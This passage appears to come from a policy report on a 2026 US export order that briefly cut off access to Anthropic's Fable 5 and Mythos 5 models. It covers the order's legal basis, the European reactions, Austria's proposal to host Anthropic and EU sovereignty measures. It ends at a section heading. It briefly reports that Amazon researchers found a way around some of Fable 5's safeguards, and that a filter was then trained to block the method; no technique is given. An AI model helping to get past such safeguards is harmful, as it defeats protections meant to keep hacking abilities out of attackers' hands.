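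Lutnick used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department normally publishes lists of what needs a licence. It can also send one company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

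Lutnick cited two powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation meant to keep American products away from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither is an obvious basis for cutting off users such as a hospital in Vienna. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

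The government's reason for the order was a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's investor and supplier, had found a way around some of them. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, and that several older and weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic ran this test itself and had good reason to play the problem down. Rozenshtein also cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said the method made a "cyber weapon" usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

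Some people suspected that the order was revenge. Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Two weeks later, however, it asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that an is-informed letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

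### Why American customers lost access too

Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the two models "for all our customers", including Americans. Press reports disagreed about who had lost access. Bertuzzi (2026), in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, published the same day, incorrectly reported that Anthropic had to cut off "all non-US users". The Next Web made the same mistake, writing that Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone outside the United States.

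Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American bank, for example, might let thousands of employees use Fable 5 through a single corporate account. Some of them would be German or Indian citizens without permanent residence, but Anthropic would see only requests from the bank's software. If Anthropic had only blocked internet addresses outside the United States, those employees would have kept their access and Anthropic would have broken the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that the same problem applied to any internal tool that passed requests to the models.

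Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a company in Munich could go back to an older version of Claude if it had not built anything that needed the new one.

### How access returned

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on 26 June. According to Tech Policy Press, Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The letter did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, so on paper Anthropic's foreign staff still needed a licence to use it.

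The government lifted all the controls on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access would begin to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that it said blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also led to harmless programming requests being refused more often. The fix does not show which side was right about the danger, since the government would have wanted one either way.

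Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide. Mythos 5 returned first to a group of American organisations, while Anthropic was still consulting the government about its foreign partners. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until September.

After its second serious conflict with the Trump administration in four months, Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the US government. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give government testers expanded access before release and assign its own engineers to help them. It would also report serious ways around its safeguards and set aside a large amount of compute for government testing and research.

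### Reactions in Germany and Brussels

The German government had been talking to Anthropic but had no access to Mythos when the order came. On 16 June the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt of the CSU, said Germany had to catch up in AI or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", according to DPA's *Minister* (2026). He expected China to have comparable models soon and thought Europe should develop its own instead of relying on partners and friends.

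osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk* summarises comments by three German members of parliament in the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. Marc Henrichmann of the CDU, who chairs the committee that oversees the intelligence services, said anyone who depends on a tool under someone else's control is "blackmailable". Konstantin von Notz, a deputy leader of the Greens in the Bundestag, called the American decision "extremely short-sighted" because it endangered IT security worldwide and would reduce demand for American products. Schätzl, who had written the SPD's investment paper with Mieves in May, felt events had confirmed his concerns. He wanted research institutes and the Federal Office for Information Security, Germany's cybersecurity agency, to be able to analyse advanced models independently.

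None of these remarks revived Mieves's idea of bringing Anthropic to Europe. Schätzl's request was more modest, and Germany could carry it out alone. But as the order had just shown, German experts could not examine a model that the US government would not let them use.

The Commission objected to the order but did not deny that there was a security problem. On 14 June its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the order a further illustration of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). Virkkunen wrote on X the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). China Daily (2026) reported that she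 called powerful AI models a "shared global challenge" on which the two sides needed to cooperate.

Politicians elsewhere were blunter. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Geert Wilders, the leader of the Dutch far right, wrote, "I want my #Anthropic Claude Fable 5 back!" Rennolds (2026) includes both statements in a collection of reactions, *'Wake-up call'*.

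In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued that such comments misread what had happened. He thought the order may have been a legitimate response to a security risk or a disproportionate one, but it was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Users in the United States also lost access, which supports his view. Henrichmann's point did not depend on hostile intent, however, because an Austrian company that needed Fable 5 on 13 June could not use it, even though Lutnick had been thinking of China.

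### Alexander Pröll's letter

Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, went further than the Germans by writing to Virkkunen to propose that Europe host Anthropic. The Austrian government released the letter on 28 June. Pröll, a member of the conservative Austrian People's Party (ÖVP), had more standing than Mieves as a junior member of the government, but he had no authority to make an offer for the EU.

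He asked her to consider the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic" in the EU, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. Europe could offer the company capital, market access, legal certainty and "a set of values that suits this company".

Legal certainty was the most attractive part of this offer because two unexpected government measures had hit Anthropic within four months. The company already had market access and needed little capital after its funding round in May.

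Pröll chose Anthropic for its principles. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* quotes his view that ethics is "a core conviction" for the company rather than marketing, and that it puts safety before speed. "This company would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free," he wrote. Mieves had made a similar argument in March. It fit the June dispute less well, because that dispute was about how well Anthropic's safeguards worked, and the US government was accusing the company of having put its product before safety.

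He also complained that the EU's single market of 450 million people had been "cut off from cutting-edge innovation" overnight. This was true of the two newest models, though American customers had lost them too. On LinkedIn he wrote that a technology Europeans do not produce and may use only with permission is "a dependency" rather than a tool.

Pröll did not explain how Anthropic would come to Europe. The Next Web noted that he could have meant a European subsidiary, a deal to keep data in Europe, an equity stake or something looser. "Participation" may point to a stake, since the usual German word, *Beteiligung*, also means a shareholding. The letter, also covered in the Austrian daily *Kronen Zeitung* (Frings, 2026, *Pröll forciert Ansiedelung eines KI-Giganten in EU*), asked only for a joint examination of the idea. Pröll expected scepticism and wrote that the real question was whether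 Europeans wanted to shape their technological future or "remain mere administrators of decisions made elsewhere".

Sceptics responded within days. *Österreich will Anthropic in die EU locken* (2026) ("Austria wants to lure Anthropic to the EU"), an article on a German financial site, gave the plan little chance of success. The Decoder called the plan unrealistic and almost an act of desperation. It argued that Anthropic was deeply patriotic, that its main concern in the Pentagon dispute had been to protect Americans, and that the company would not risk retaliation from Trump. But it acknowledged that Europe had some leverage, because American developers count on European revenue to pay for their next models and data centres.

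Anthropic's statements support the sceptics, because the company wanted better rules in the US rather than the way out Pröll was offering. Even on the day of the order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it used a fair and transparent process set out in law. It called the order a misunderstanding.

His timing was also unlucky, because Washington had begun to relax the order two days before the letter became public and lifted it two days afterwards. Virkkunen's office had not responded publicly by 29 June, and Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment. The closest Anthropic came to a reply was in July, when a representative appeared before members of the European Parliament. He said the company would keep working with the US government on "a sustainable framework" that customers and governments abroad could rely on, according to IAPP.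 He also welcomed the company's talks with the Commission and ENISA, but treated both as partners of an American company.

### Would a European seat have protected European users?

Pröll assumed that Washington would find it harder to cut off Europeans if Anthropic were established in Europe. US export rules generally still apply to an American-made item after it leaves the country, wherever its owner is based. The June order covered exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within a foreign country.

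If Anthropic had moved its legal seat to Munich in the spring but left its computers and most of its researchers in America, Lutnick would have sent his letter to the American subsidiary, which would have had to obey it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that "foreign person" includes organisations incorporated outside the United States, so the subsidiary might also have needed a licence to share the models with its German parent.

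Sending a model's weights from California to Munich is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a question over the internet. A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy without the developer's help. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself.

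Such a transfer does not always need a licence. The Biden administration issued a rule on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Claude models already ran in Amazon's Frankfurt data centre. An is-informed letter can reimpose the licence requirement immediately. After 12 June 2026, Anthropic would have needed a licence to send Fable 5's weights to Munich. If a copy had already been there, supplying it to an operator in Vienna would have been a re-export, and giving it to another German company could have been an in-country transfer.

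American officials could not have switched off a computer in Munich themselves. They would have relied on penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations, and on their power over everything Anthropic still had in the United States. Anthropic earned most of its revenue there, so it would have been very unlikely to defy them. An EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran, and the EU could in theory have extended it to export orders like this one. But the law did little to keep European companies in Iran after Trump restored sanctions in 2018, because most of them valued the American market more.

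Britain's experience is the closest test of whether hosting Anthropic would protect a country's access to its models. Anthropic already had a research team in London and had worked with the British AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but Britain still lost access to the models. Al Carns, a member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had "switched off" the most advanced AI on the planet while British researchers were studying it and hospitals were trying it out.

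The export rules can also cover know-how. If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled technology to a German colleague in the same room, the law can treat the conversation as an export to Germany, known as a deemed export. People can take general skills and published research abroad, as Mistral's founders did. A Munich laboratory that needed Anthropic's unpublished training methods would have faced more legal risk. The June order named only the two models, but a later letter could have covered the methods used to build them.

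### The weak point in the order

The government had a much less certain legal basis for treating ordinary use of Claude as an export. When someone in Vienna asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

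Harvard Law Review considers the government's best argument, that access to a model might amount to a transfer of technology. A foreign competitor can send the model a huge number of questions and train an imitation on its answers, a method known as distillation. But the department's own rules do not count merely potential access as a release. They also let foreigners in the United States receive programs in the form a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the original code. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make every conversation with Claude an export.

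Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made this argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later. If the courts had accepted the argument, Europeans would have had more legal protection using a model in California remotely than relying on a European base that needed the model's weights sent to it. Sending the weights to Munich would have given the government a strong case for export control instead of a doubtful one.

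In July, Kessler told the congressional committee that companies now knew the department had "tools" it could use to limit the spread of models if they ignored the government's voluntary testing framework.

### Models trained in Europe

A model trained wholly in Europe, with European code and without Claude's weights or other controlled American technology, would not be an American product, so Lutnick could not have stopped its use with a letter to Anthropic. A European branch of Anthropic might in theory have trained such a model, but only without most of what made Anthropic worth attracting.

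The United States would have kept some influence. It also claims authority over certain foreign products made with American technology, and has used this power to restrict sales of foreign-made chips to China. The abandoned 2025 rule would have extended that authority to some models that foreign companies trained on advanced chips. European developers, including Mistral, rely heavily on Nvidia's chips, and the US government could also block sales of the next generation to them.

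These measures would have been much slower and more conspicuous than a private letter. The United States would have had to make a new rule against a company from an allied country, and the developer would have kept its chips, model and customers in the meantime.

Publishing a model's weights gives users even stronger protection, because the export regulations generally exempt published software. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, and with a model like Mythos it had good reasons not to. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and the investor Xiaoyin Qu suggested that companies run these models on their own computers. The Decoder objected that Europe would exchange dependence on Washington for dependence on Beijing. China could withhold its next models, but it could not take back a copy already running on a German company's computers.

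For anyone who wanted Claude in particular, an agreement with Washington was a more direct solution than a new headquarters. Lutnick's second letter had already exempted selected organisations and their foreign employees. He could have written a similar exemption for the EU or for individual European governments without Anthropic having to move. The Commission had held talks with Washington about restoring access, according to The Next Web. But an exemption would have depended on American goodwill, and Washington could have withdrawn it quickly.

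### The German, British and Austrian proposals

| | Germany | Britain | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date (2026) | March | April | June |
| Author and authority | Matthias Mieves, a member of parliament with no power to make an offer | Civil servants in the technology ministry, with support from the prime minister's office | Alexander Pröll, a junior member of the government with no power to act for the EU |
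| Trigger | The exclusion of Anthropic from US government work | The same exclusion | The June export order |
| Offer | A base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, European investors and a guaranteed partnership | A larger London office and a dual listing | A joint study of bringing Anthropic to the EU, with capital and legal certainty |
| Outcome | No public answer from Merz or von der Leyen | A much larger office, probably planned already; no London listing | No public answer from Virkkunen's office in the first days; access returned on 1 July without a move |

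Pröll had the best reason of the three to be alarmed, because he was reacting to a loss that Europeans had suffered. Mieves and the British officials were reacting to Anthropic's loss of American government customers, which gave them a chance to attract the company but did not affect anyone in Europe.

The British plan was the easiest to carry out because it left the American company intact. It would not have protected British users from the June order, and its proponents do not appear to have promised that it would. Mieves and Pröll both hoped for more independence from Washington, which would have required European weights, compute and know-how as well as a company established in Europe. Pröll knew about the June order when he wrote his letter, but the letter did not explain how a company established in the EU could have ignored it.

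## What Germany and the EU did instead, June to December 2026

Between Mieves's letter and December 2026, Anthropic announced or leased new offices in London, Milan, Madrid and Zurich, but its headquarters and most of its computers remained in the United States. Mieves had wanted a base for the company, European capital and a lasting partnership. Europe got something in each of these areas, but rarely what he had asked for.

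### More offices, mostly outside the EU

In November 2025 Anthropic employed nearly 200 people across Europe, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025). By late May 2026 it had about 200 in London alone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026).

Anthropic already had its headquarters for Europe, the Middle East and Africa in Dublin before anyone proposed bringing the company to Europe. In early 2026 it announced a new office there, six times the size of the old one, for 200 additional employees in engineering, sales, finance, legal and operations. Engineers Ireland reports that the region's revenue had grown elevenfold in a year, compared with the ninefold growth Anthropic had announced in November.

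On 27 May Anthropic (2026) announced its Milan office, the sixth in Europe, to work with Italian companies and software developers. A Madrid office followed in September, according to Economía Digital's *Anthropic, el gigante de la IA, aterriza en España* (2026). In November the company was reportedly about to rent space for some 150 workplaces in central Zurich, according to Conzett's *Anthropic baut Zürcher Standort laut Bericht deutlich aus* (2026).

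The new London building has room for about 800 people. The Zurich lease and the extra jobs in Dublin bring the total to roughly 1,150 places, more than four-fifths of them outside the EU, in Britain and Switzerland. Mieves had hoped to attract this growth to Berlin, Paris or Munich.

In October, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and the private equity firm Hg were setting up an AI consultancy for European companies, with hubs in London and Berlin (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*). Consultants in Berlin could help manufacturers use Claude, but they would not design models, so the hub would bring Germany little of the knowledge that made Anthropic worth attracting.

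Anthropic's European announcements are also mostly about businesses. The Italian customers it named in May include the insurers Generali and Unipol, the energy group Enel and the tyre maker Pirelli, but no ministry or public authority. Its most important arrangement with a European public body was probably ENISA's access to Mythos. Anthropic does not appear to have signed any government contract in the EU comparable to the one it lost at the Pentagon.

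### Claude on European computers

A European company can buy Claude from Anthropic directly or through a cloud provider, and the choice determines where its data goes. Customers who buy directly can restrict processing to the United States or allow it anywhere in the world, but they cannot restrict it to Europe. Anthropic stores their data in the United States. *Data residency*, in Anthropic's technical documentation, still listed only these options in late October.

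Amazon offered more, running Claude Opus 4.7 in Ireland and Stockholm from April, with Frankfurt connected to them, according to cloudmagazin (2026). The German law firm Heuking (2026) explains that Amazon operates the computers for this product, Claude in Amazon Bedrock, and says it gives Anthropic no access to them. With a second, similarly named product, Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model itself and data may leave Amazon's systems. At launch, that product had no option for keeping data in the EU.

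Microsoft may bring Claude to more European offices than either. On 5 November Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, announced that Claude would run inside the company's "EU Data Boundary" by the end of the year. Microsoft promises to store and process customers' data within this area, which covers the EU and the four European Free Trade Association countries, including Switzerland and Norway. The change applies to Copilot, the AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel.

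Lamanna's *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) noted that Claude was then off by default in Copilot for European customers. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would switch it on by default on 9 December unless an administrator had disabled it.

These arrangements help a bank or hospital comply with European data protection rules, but they do less to protect sovereignty. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. InfoQ (2026) points out that the law applies to Anthropic wherever Claude runs. It also applies to Amazon and Microsoft, since they are American companies too. A server in Stockholm would not have kept Fable 5 available in June either, because Anthropic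 had to switch the model off for everyone.

Anthropic also kept ordering most of its new computing capacity in the United States, even from a European supplier. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August it agreed to pay the London company $45 billion (about €39 billion at the March exchange rate) over six years for computers in West Virginia. Anthropic also set up a data centre venture with the Australian investor Macquarie and the Singaporean fund GIC, which had helped lead its February funding round. According to Telecompaper's *Anthropic brings in Macquarie, GIC to fund new data centres*, the venture would also begin in the United States.

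### The Technological Sovereignty Package

The Commission proposed its main answer to Europe's dependence, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the US export order. It consists of two proposed laws and two policy papers, one on open-source software and the other on AI in the energy system. Von der Leyen said that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

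The Cloud and AI Development Act is the proposed law that matters most for companies like Anthropic and Mistral. The Commission aims to use it to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years and to reach the capacity Europe needs by 2035. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, governments would designate "acceleration zones" where data centre projects get permits more easily. They would also assess the risks of their dependence on foreign suppliers, and public bodies would buy cloud and AI services under common rules.

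Those buying rules come closest to what the first school of digital sovereignty wants, since they would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts (Daily Sabah, *EU unveils tech sovereignty package to advance own AI, cloud capacity*, 2026). But only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would require a strong European sovereignty standard, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Amazon could therefore keep offering Claude to most European authorities.

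Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads an industry campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and thought the Commission had weakened its plans under pressure from Washington. *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, reports that several European organisations supported the proposal, while critics, mostly non-European, considered it discriminatory. That charge looks exaggerated if 90 percent of contracts stay open to everyone, though the remaining 10 percent may include some of the most valuable work.

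The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, also gave the proposal's assessment a negative second opinion. In the same file, the board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, a conclusion on a version submitted on 30 April allowed the responsible department to proceed.

The Commission's second proposed law, the Chips Act 2.0, would support the design and production of advanced chips in Europe and limit permitting to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must agree on the text of both laws.

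That usually takes well over a year. In mid-November the Parliament's researchers still listed the Cloud and AI Development Act as legislation in progress, and MEPs were pushing to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). Six months after the proposal, no data centre had yet received a faster permit under the Act.

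### Where the €422 billion would come from

News reports valued the package at €422 billion over about ten years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), an analysis by a European digital policy group, describes the headline figures as mostly "mobilisation targets", meaning investment the Commission hopes to prompt rather than EU spending. The Commission would use a smaller amount of public money to attract private investors, much as Schätzl and Mieves had proposed in May.

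The main source of public money would be a new European Competitiveness Fund in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. National governments have to agree on that budget unanimously, and the money could not be spent before 2028. Nolan reported in June that the Commission had not yet confirmed how it would finance the total and that it would consult governments and the European Investment Bank.

| Amount | Purpose | Status |
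|---|---|---|
| €120 billion | Chips | Investment target |
| €200 billion | Data centres by 2036 | Investment target |
| €100 billion | Cloud, AI and gigafactories | Investment target |
| €2 billion | Open-source software, over seven years | Proposed |
| About €30 billion | Seven AI gigafactories | Planned; presumably part of the €100 billion |
| More than €1 billion | European Future AI Lab | Agreed initial funding, public and private |

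The European Future AI Lab has the smallest budget in the table but is the closest to becoming real. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that European countries have agreed to set up the joint laboratory with private companies to work on frontier models. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027. Its initial budget is roughly what Anthropic earned in a week in the third quarter of 2026, which could pay for good research but hardly for training and running a competitor to Claude.

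The laboratory resembles Abbou's idea of giving European researchers a reason to stay, but Anthropic is not a partner. Europeans will own the results, and the US government cannot withdraw them by sending a letter to a US company.

### Seven gigafactories and 15 percent of the world's compute

EU leaders held their first long discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November. Von der Leyen told them that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion and needed at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). Even if the Commission reached its €422 billion target, it would fall at least €78 billion short.

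Anthropic's contract with Nscale is worth more than all seven gigafactories together. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic is renting capacity for six years while the EU is paying to build. The gigafactories would also serve many companies and universities, while Anthropic will have sole use of its West Virginia capacity.

At the end of November the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a more ambitious blueprint for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's computing capacity by 2030 and to concentrate on fields such as health, manufacturing and robotics (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026). The blueprint is a recommendation that neither Parliament nor the governments have to follow.

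The 15 percent target is much harder to meet than the Commission's plan to triple capacity. In June, Clemens Fuest of the ifo Institute put Europe's share of AI infrastructure at less than 5 percent. Even starting from exactly 5 percent, Europe would need about 3.4 times its present capacity to reach 15 percent if the rest of the world stopped building, and about 6.7 times if the rest of the world doubled its capacity by 2030. Tripling by 2031 to 2033, as the Commission proposes, would add too little capacity and come too late, and American companies will probably double theirs before 2030.

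### Anthropic before the European Parliament

On 14 July Anthropic appeared before the Parliament's internal market committee, which had first invited it in the spring. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told Politico afterwards that the hearing made it clear "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe", according to IAPP.

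Her anger is understandable, since the members mainly wanted to discuss politics. Washington had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two weeks earlier. Dirk Gotink, also from the Netherlands, said the episode showed the transatlantic partnership might be less solid than Europeans had expected. He added that the United States led in AI while the EU was trying to catch up. Greenberg acknowledged that the past month had brought "additional geopolitical complexity" and promised continued cooperation with Washington.

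Van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people safe in Europe as well as in the United States, how it would stop its model from falling into the wrong hands, and whether anyone might use the model as a weapon "for geopolitical gain". Greenberg pointed to Project Glasswing, which had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. He also warned that competitors would have models with similar hacking abilities within months, so the whole field had to prepare.

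That was a reasonable answer to the question about hackers, but it did not cover what Anthropic would do if Washington again ordered it to cut off Europeans. IAPP reports no promise to keep serving them, and Anthropic could not honestly have made one because it has to obey US export law. Heck could not have changed the company's position, even by explaining it better.

At the same hearing, Lucilla Sioli, head of the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, presented a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI. She said it contained "a blueprint to organize access to the models", including the choice of trusted users. The plan offered a more practical route to a partnership. European authorities could use the blueprint to agree in advance which agencies and companies should get a model like Mythos first. The developer would still have to agree, and so would the US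 government if it imposed another licence requirement.

### What the AI Office can enforce

On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and require access to a model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce that risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, so a fine based on the full year could exceed $1 billion.

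If Anthropic wants to sell a model in Europe, these powers let the Commission check whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards work.

But the Act is a safety law, and it gives Europeans no right to use a model. Officials could study Mythos if they had access for an evaluation, but a Bavarian power company that wanted to use it to search its own software for flaws would still need Anthropic's permission. A developer can also avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe. The heaviest penalty, withdrawal, would take the model away from the same customers who lost Fable 5 in June.

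The powers would help least in a conflict with Washington. If the Commerce Department barred foreigners from a new model and the AI Office demanded access to it, Anthropic would have to break either American law, risking criminal penalties, or European law, risking a fine. Because most of its business is in the United States, it would almost certainly obey Washington. European officials could then fine the company, but they still would not have access to the model.

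### The Greens' motion in the Bundestag

The most detailed German response to the June shut-off came from the opposition. On 2 July the Greens introduced a motion, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* ("Making Europe a home for AI"; Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues, 2026). It calls the American order a renewed "wake-up call" and concludes that Europe needs "AI made in Europe". The Greens shared Mieves's worry but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Their motion mentions Anthropic only as an example of dependence and does not propose bringing it to Germany.

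Lenhard and colleagues want at least €100 billion over the coming years for AI and the technology it needs, mainly through the planned European Competitiveness Fund. They also ask the German government to oppose across-the-board cuts to the Commission's budget proposal. The state would become an "anchor customer" for trustworthy European and open-source AI, buying enough to give young companies steady income and a customer they can point to when selling to others. This is close to the procurement guarantee Schätzl and Mieves suggested. Lenhard and colleagues cite a finding that only 7 percent of German start-ups have ever won a public contract.

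Their plan differs most from Mieves's letter in the kind of AI it favours. They argue that Germany's best chance lies in smaller models for industry, trained on data that German factories already have, and that its success does not depend only on ever larger models. A model that predicts when a machine tool will fail needs far less compute than Claude, but unlike Mythos, it would not help ENISA find unknown flaws in an operating system.

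The motion also calls for a full inventory of Germany's digital dependencies, starting with public authorities and critical infrastructure, and binding timetables for reducing them. The inventory would cost far less than a gigafactory and may be the motion's most useful demand, because nobody can judge how much damage another shut-off would do without knowing who uses which model for what.

The motion had little chance of passing. The coalition parties held 328 of the 630 seats, and they rarely vote for opposition motions even when they agree with parts of them. Even if it had passed, the motion would not have created a budget or bound Merz, because the Bundestag can only call on the government to take such steps.

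Merz's government does not appear to have made Anthropic an offer in 2026. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger's best-known AI measure is the government's plan for applying the AI Act in Germany, presented in February. According to Kaufmann, he promised "a lean AI oversight structure" that would focus on the needs of business. The plan may have made Germany a little more attractive to AI companies, but it added no compute. Germany's best prospect of large-scale public support for compute was to host one of the EU's gigafactories.

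### European providers or guaranteed access

The June order gave supporters of European ownership their best argument. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight. The order lasted only 19 days, but a company deciding what to build its software on has to consider the risk of another. Arno Schäfer runs the Finnish cloud provider UpCloud, which sells an alternative to the American clouds and so benefits from that worry. He says his customers now treat sovereignty as a matter of keeping their businesses running.

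Their difficulty is that Europe has few credible alternatives to the leading American models, as Birchall (2026) found in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*. Mistral still trailed them, although in June it was reportedly discussing a $3.5 billion funding round at a valuation of $23.2 billion. In a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute, 43 percent of organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they chose where to run AI.

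Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe needs to match the Americans. She questions whether an all-out race is worthwhile if their models are only a few percentage points better. She would prefer smaller models that run in smaller data centres, and alliances with like-minded countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the EU to pool compute with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

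Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, wants Europe to keep using American models while reducing its most critical dependencies. He considers complete independence too expensive and strategically misguided. He calls sovereignty "a continuum" and says Europe should secure control over the parts of the technology that give it leverage. Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt AI, much of it American, but comparing the EU's budget with Anthropic's contracts makes his point about cost hard to dispute.

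Much of the disagreement is about how good a model has to be for a particular job. A town hall using a model to draft letters would hardly notice the gap Wachter describes. In computer security, however, the gap can decide the outcome, as the British tests of Mythos in April showed. Attackers will use the best model they can get, so defenders with a weaker one are at a disadvantage.

This creates a problem for the Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission wants to favour European suppliers in the most sensitive public contracts because foreign control is most dangerous there, but a weaker model would also do the most harm in some of that work. An agency that protects power stations might be less exposed to US government control if it used a European model, but more vulnerable to hackers.

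Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that a country is sovereign if it has substantial abilities of its own in key technologies and can decide independently where to buy the rest. That definition leaves room for both kinds of supplier. A German ministry could use Claude for its hardest problems and keep a European or openly published model ready for everything else. If it had tested that second model on its daily work before 12 June, it could have kept most services running through another shut-off, even one that covered every version of Claude.

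## The court rulings and Anthropic's standing in Washington, March to December 2026

Mieves's proposal assumed that the break with Washington had given Anthropic a reason to look for another base. On 26 March, two weeks after DW reported his letter, a federal judge in San Francisco suspended most of the measures that had caused the break. By December Anthropic had won one of its two lawsuits, lost the other at the first attempt, accepted new safety commitments from the White House and sold shares on an American exchange, but the Pentagon still refused to buy Claude.

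### Why two courts heard the dispute

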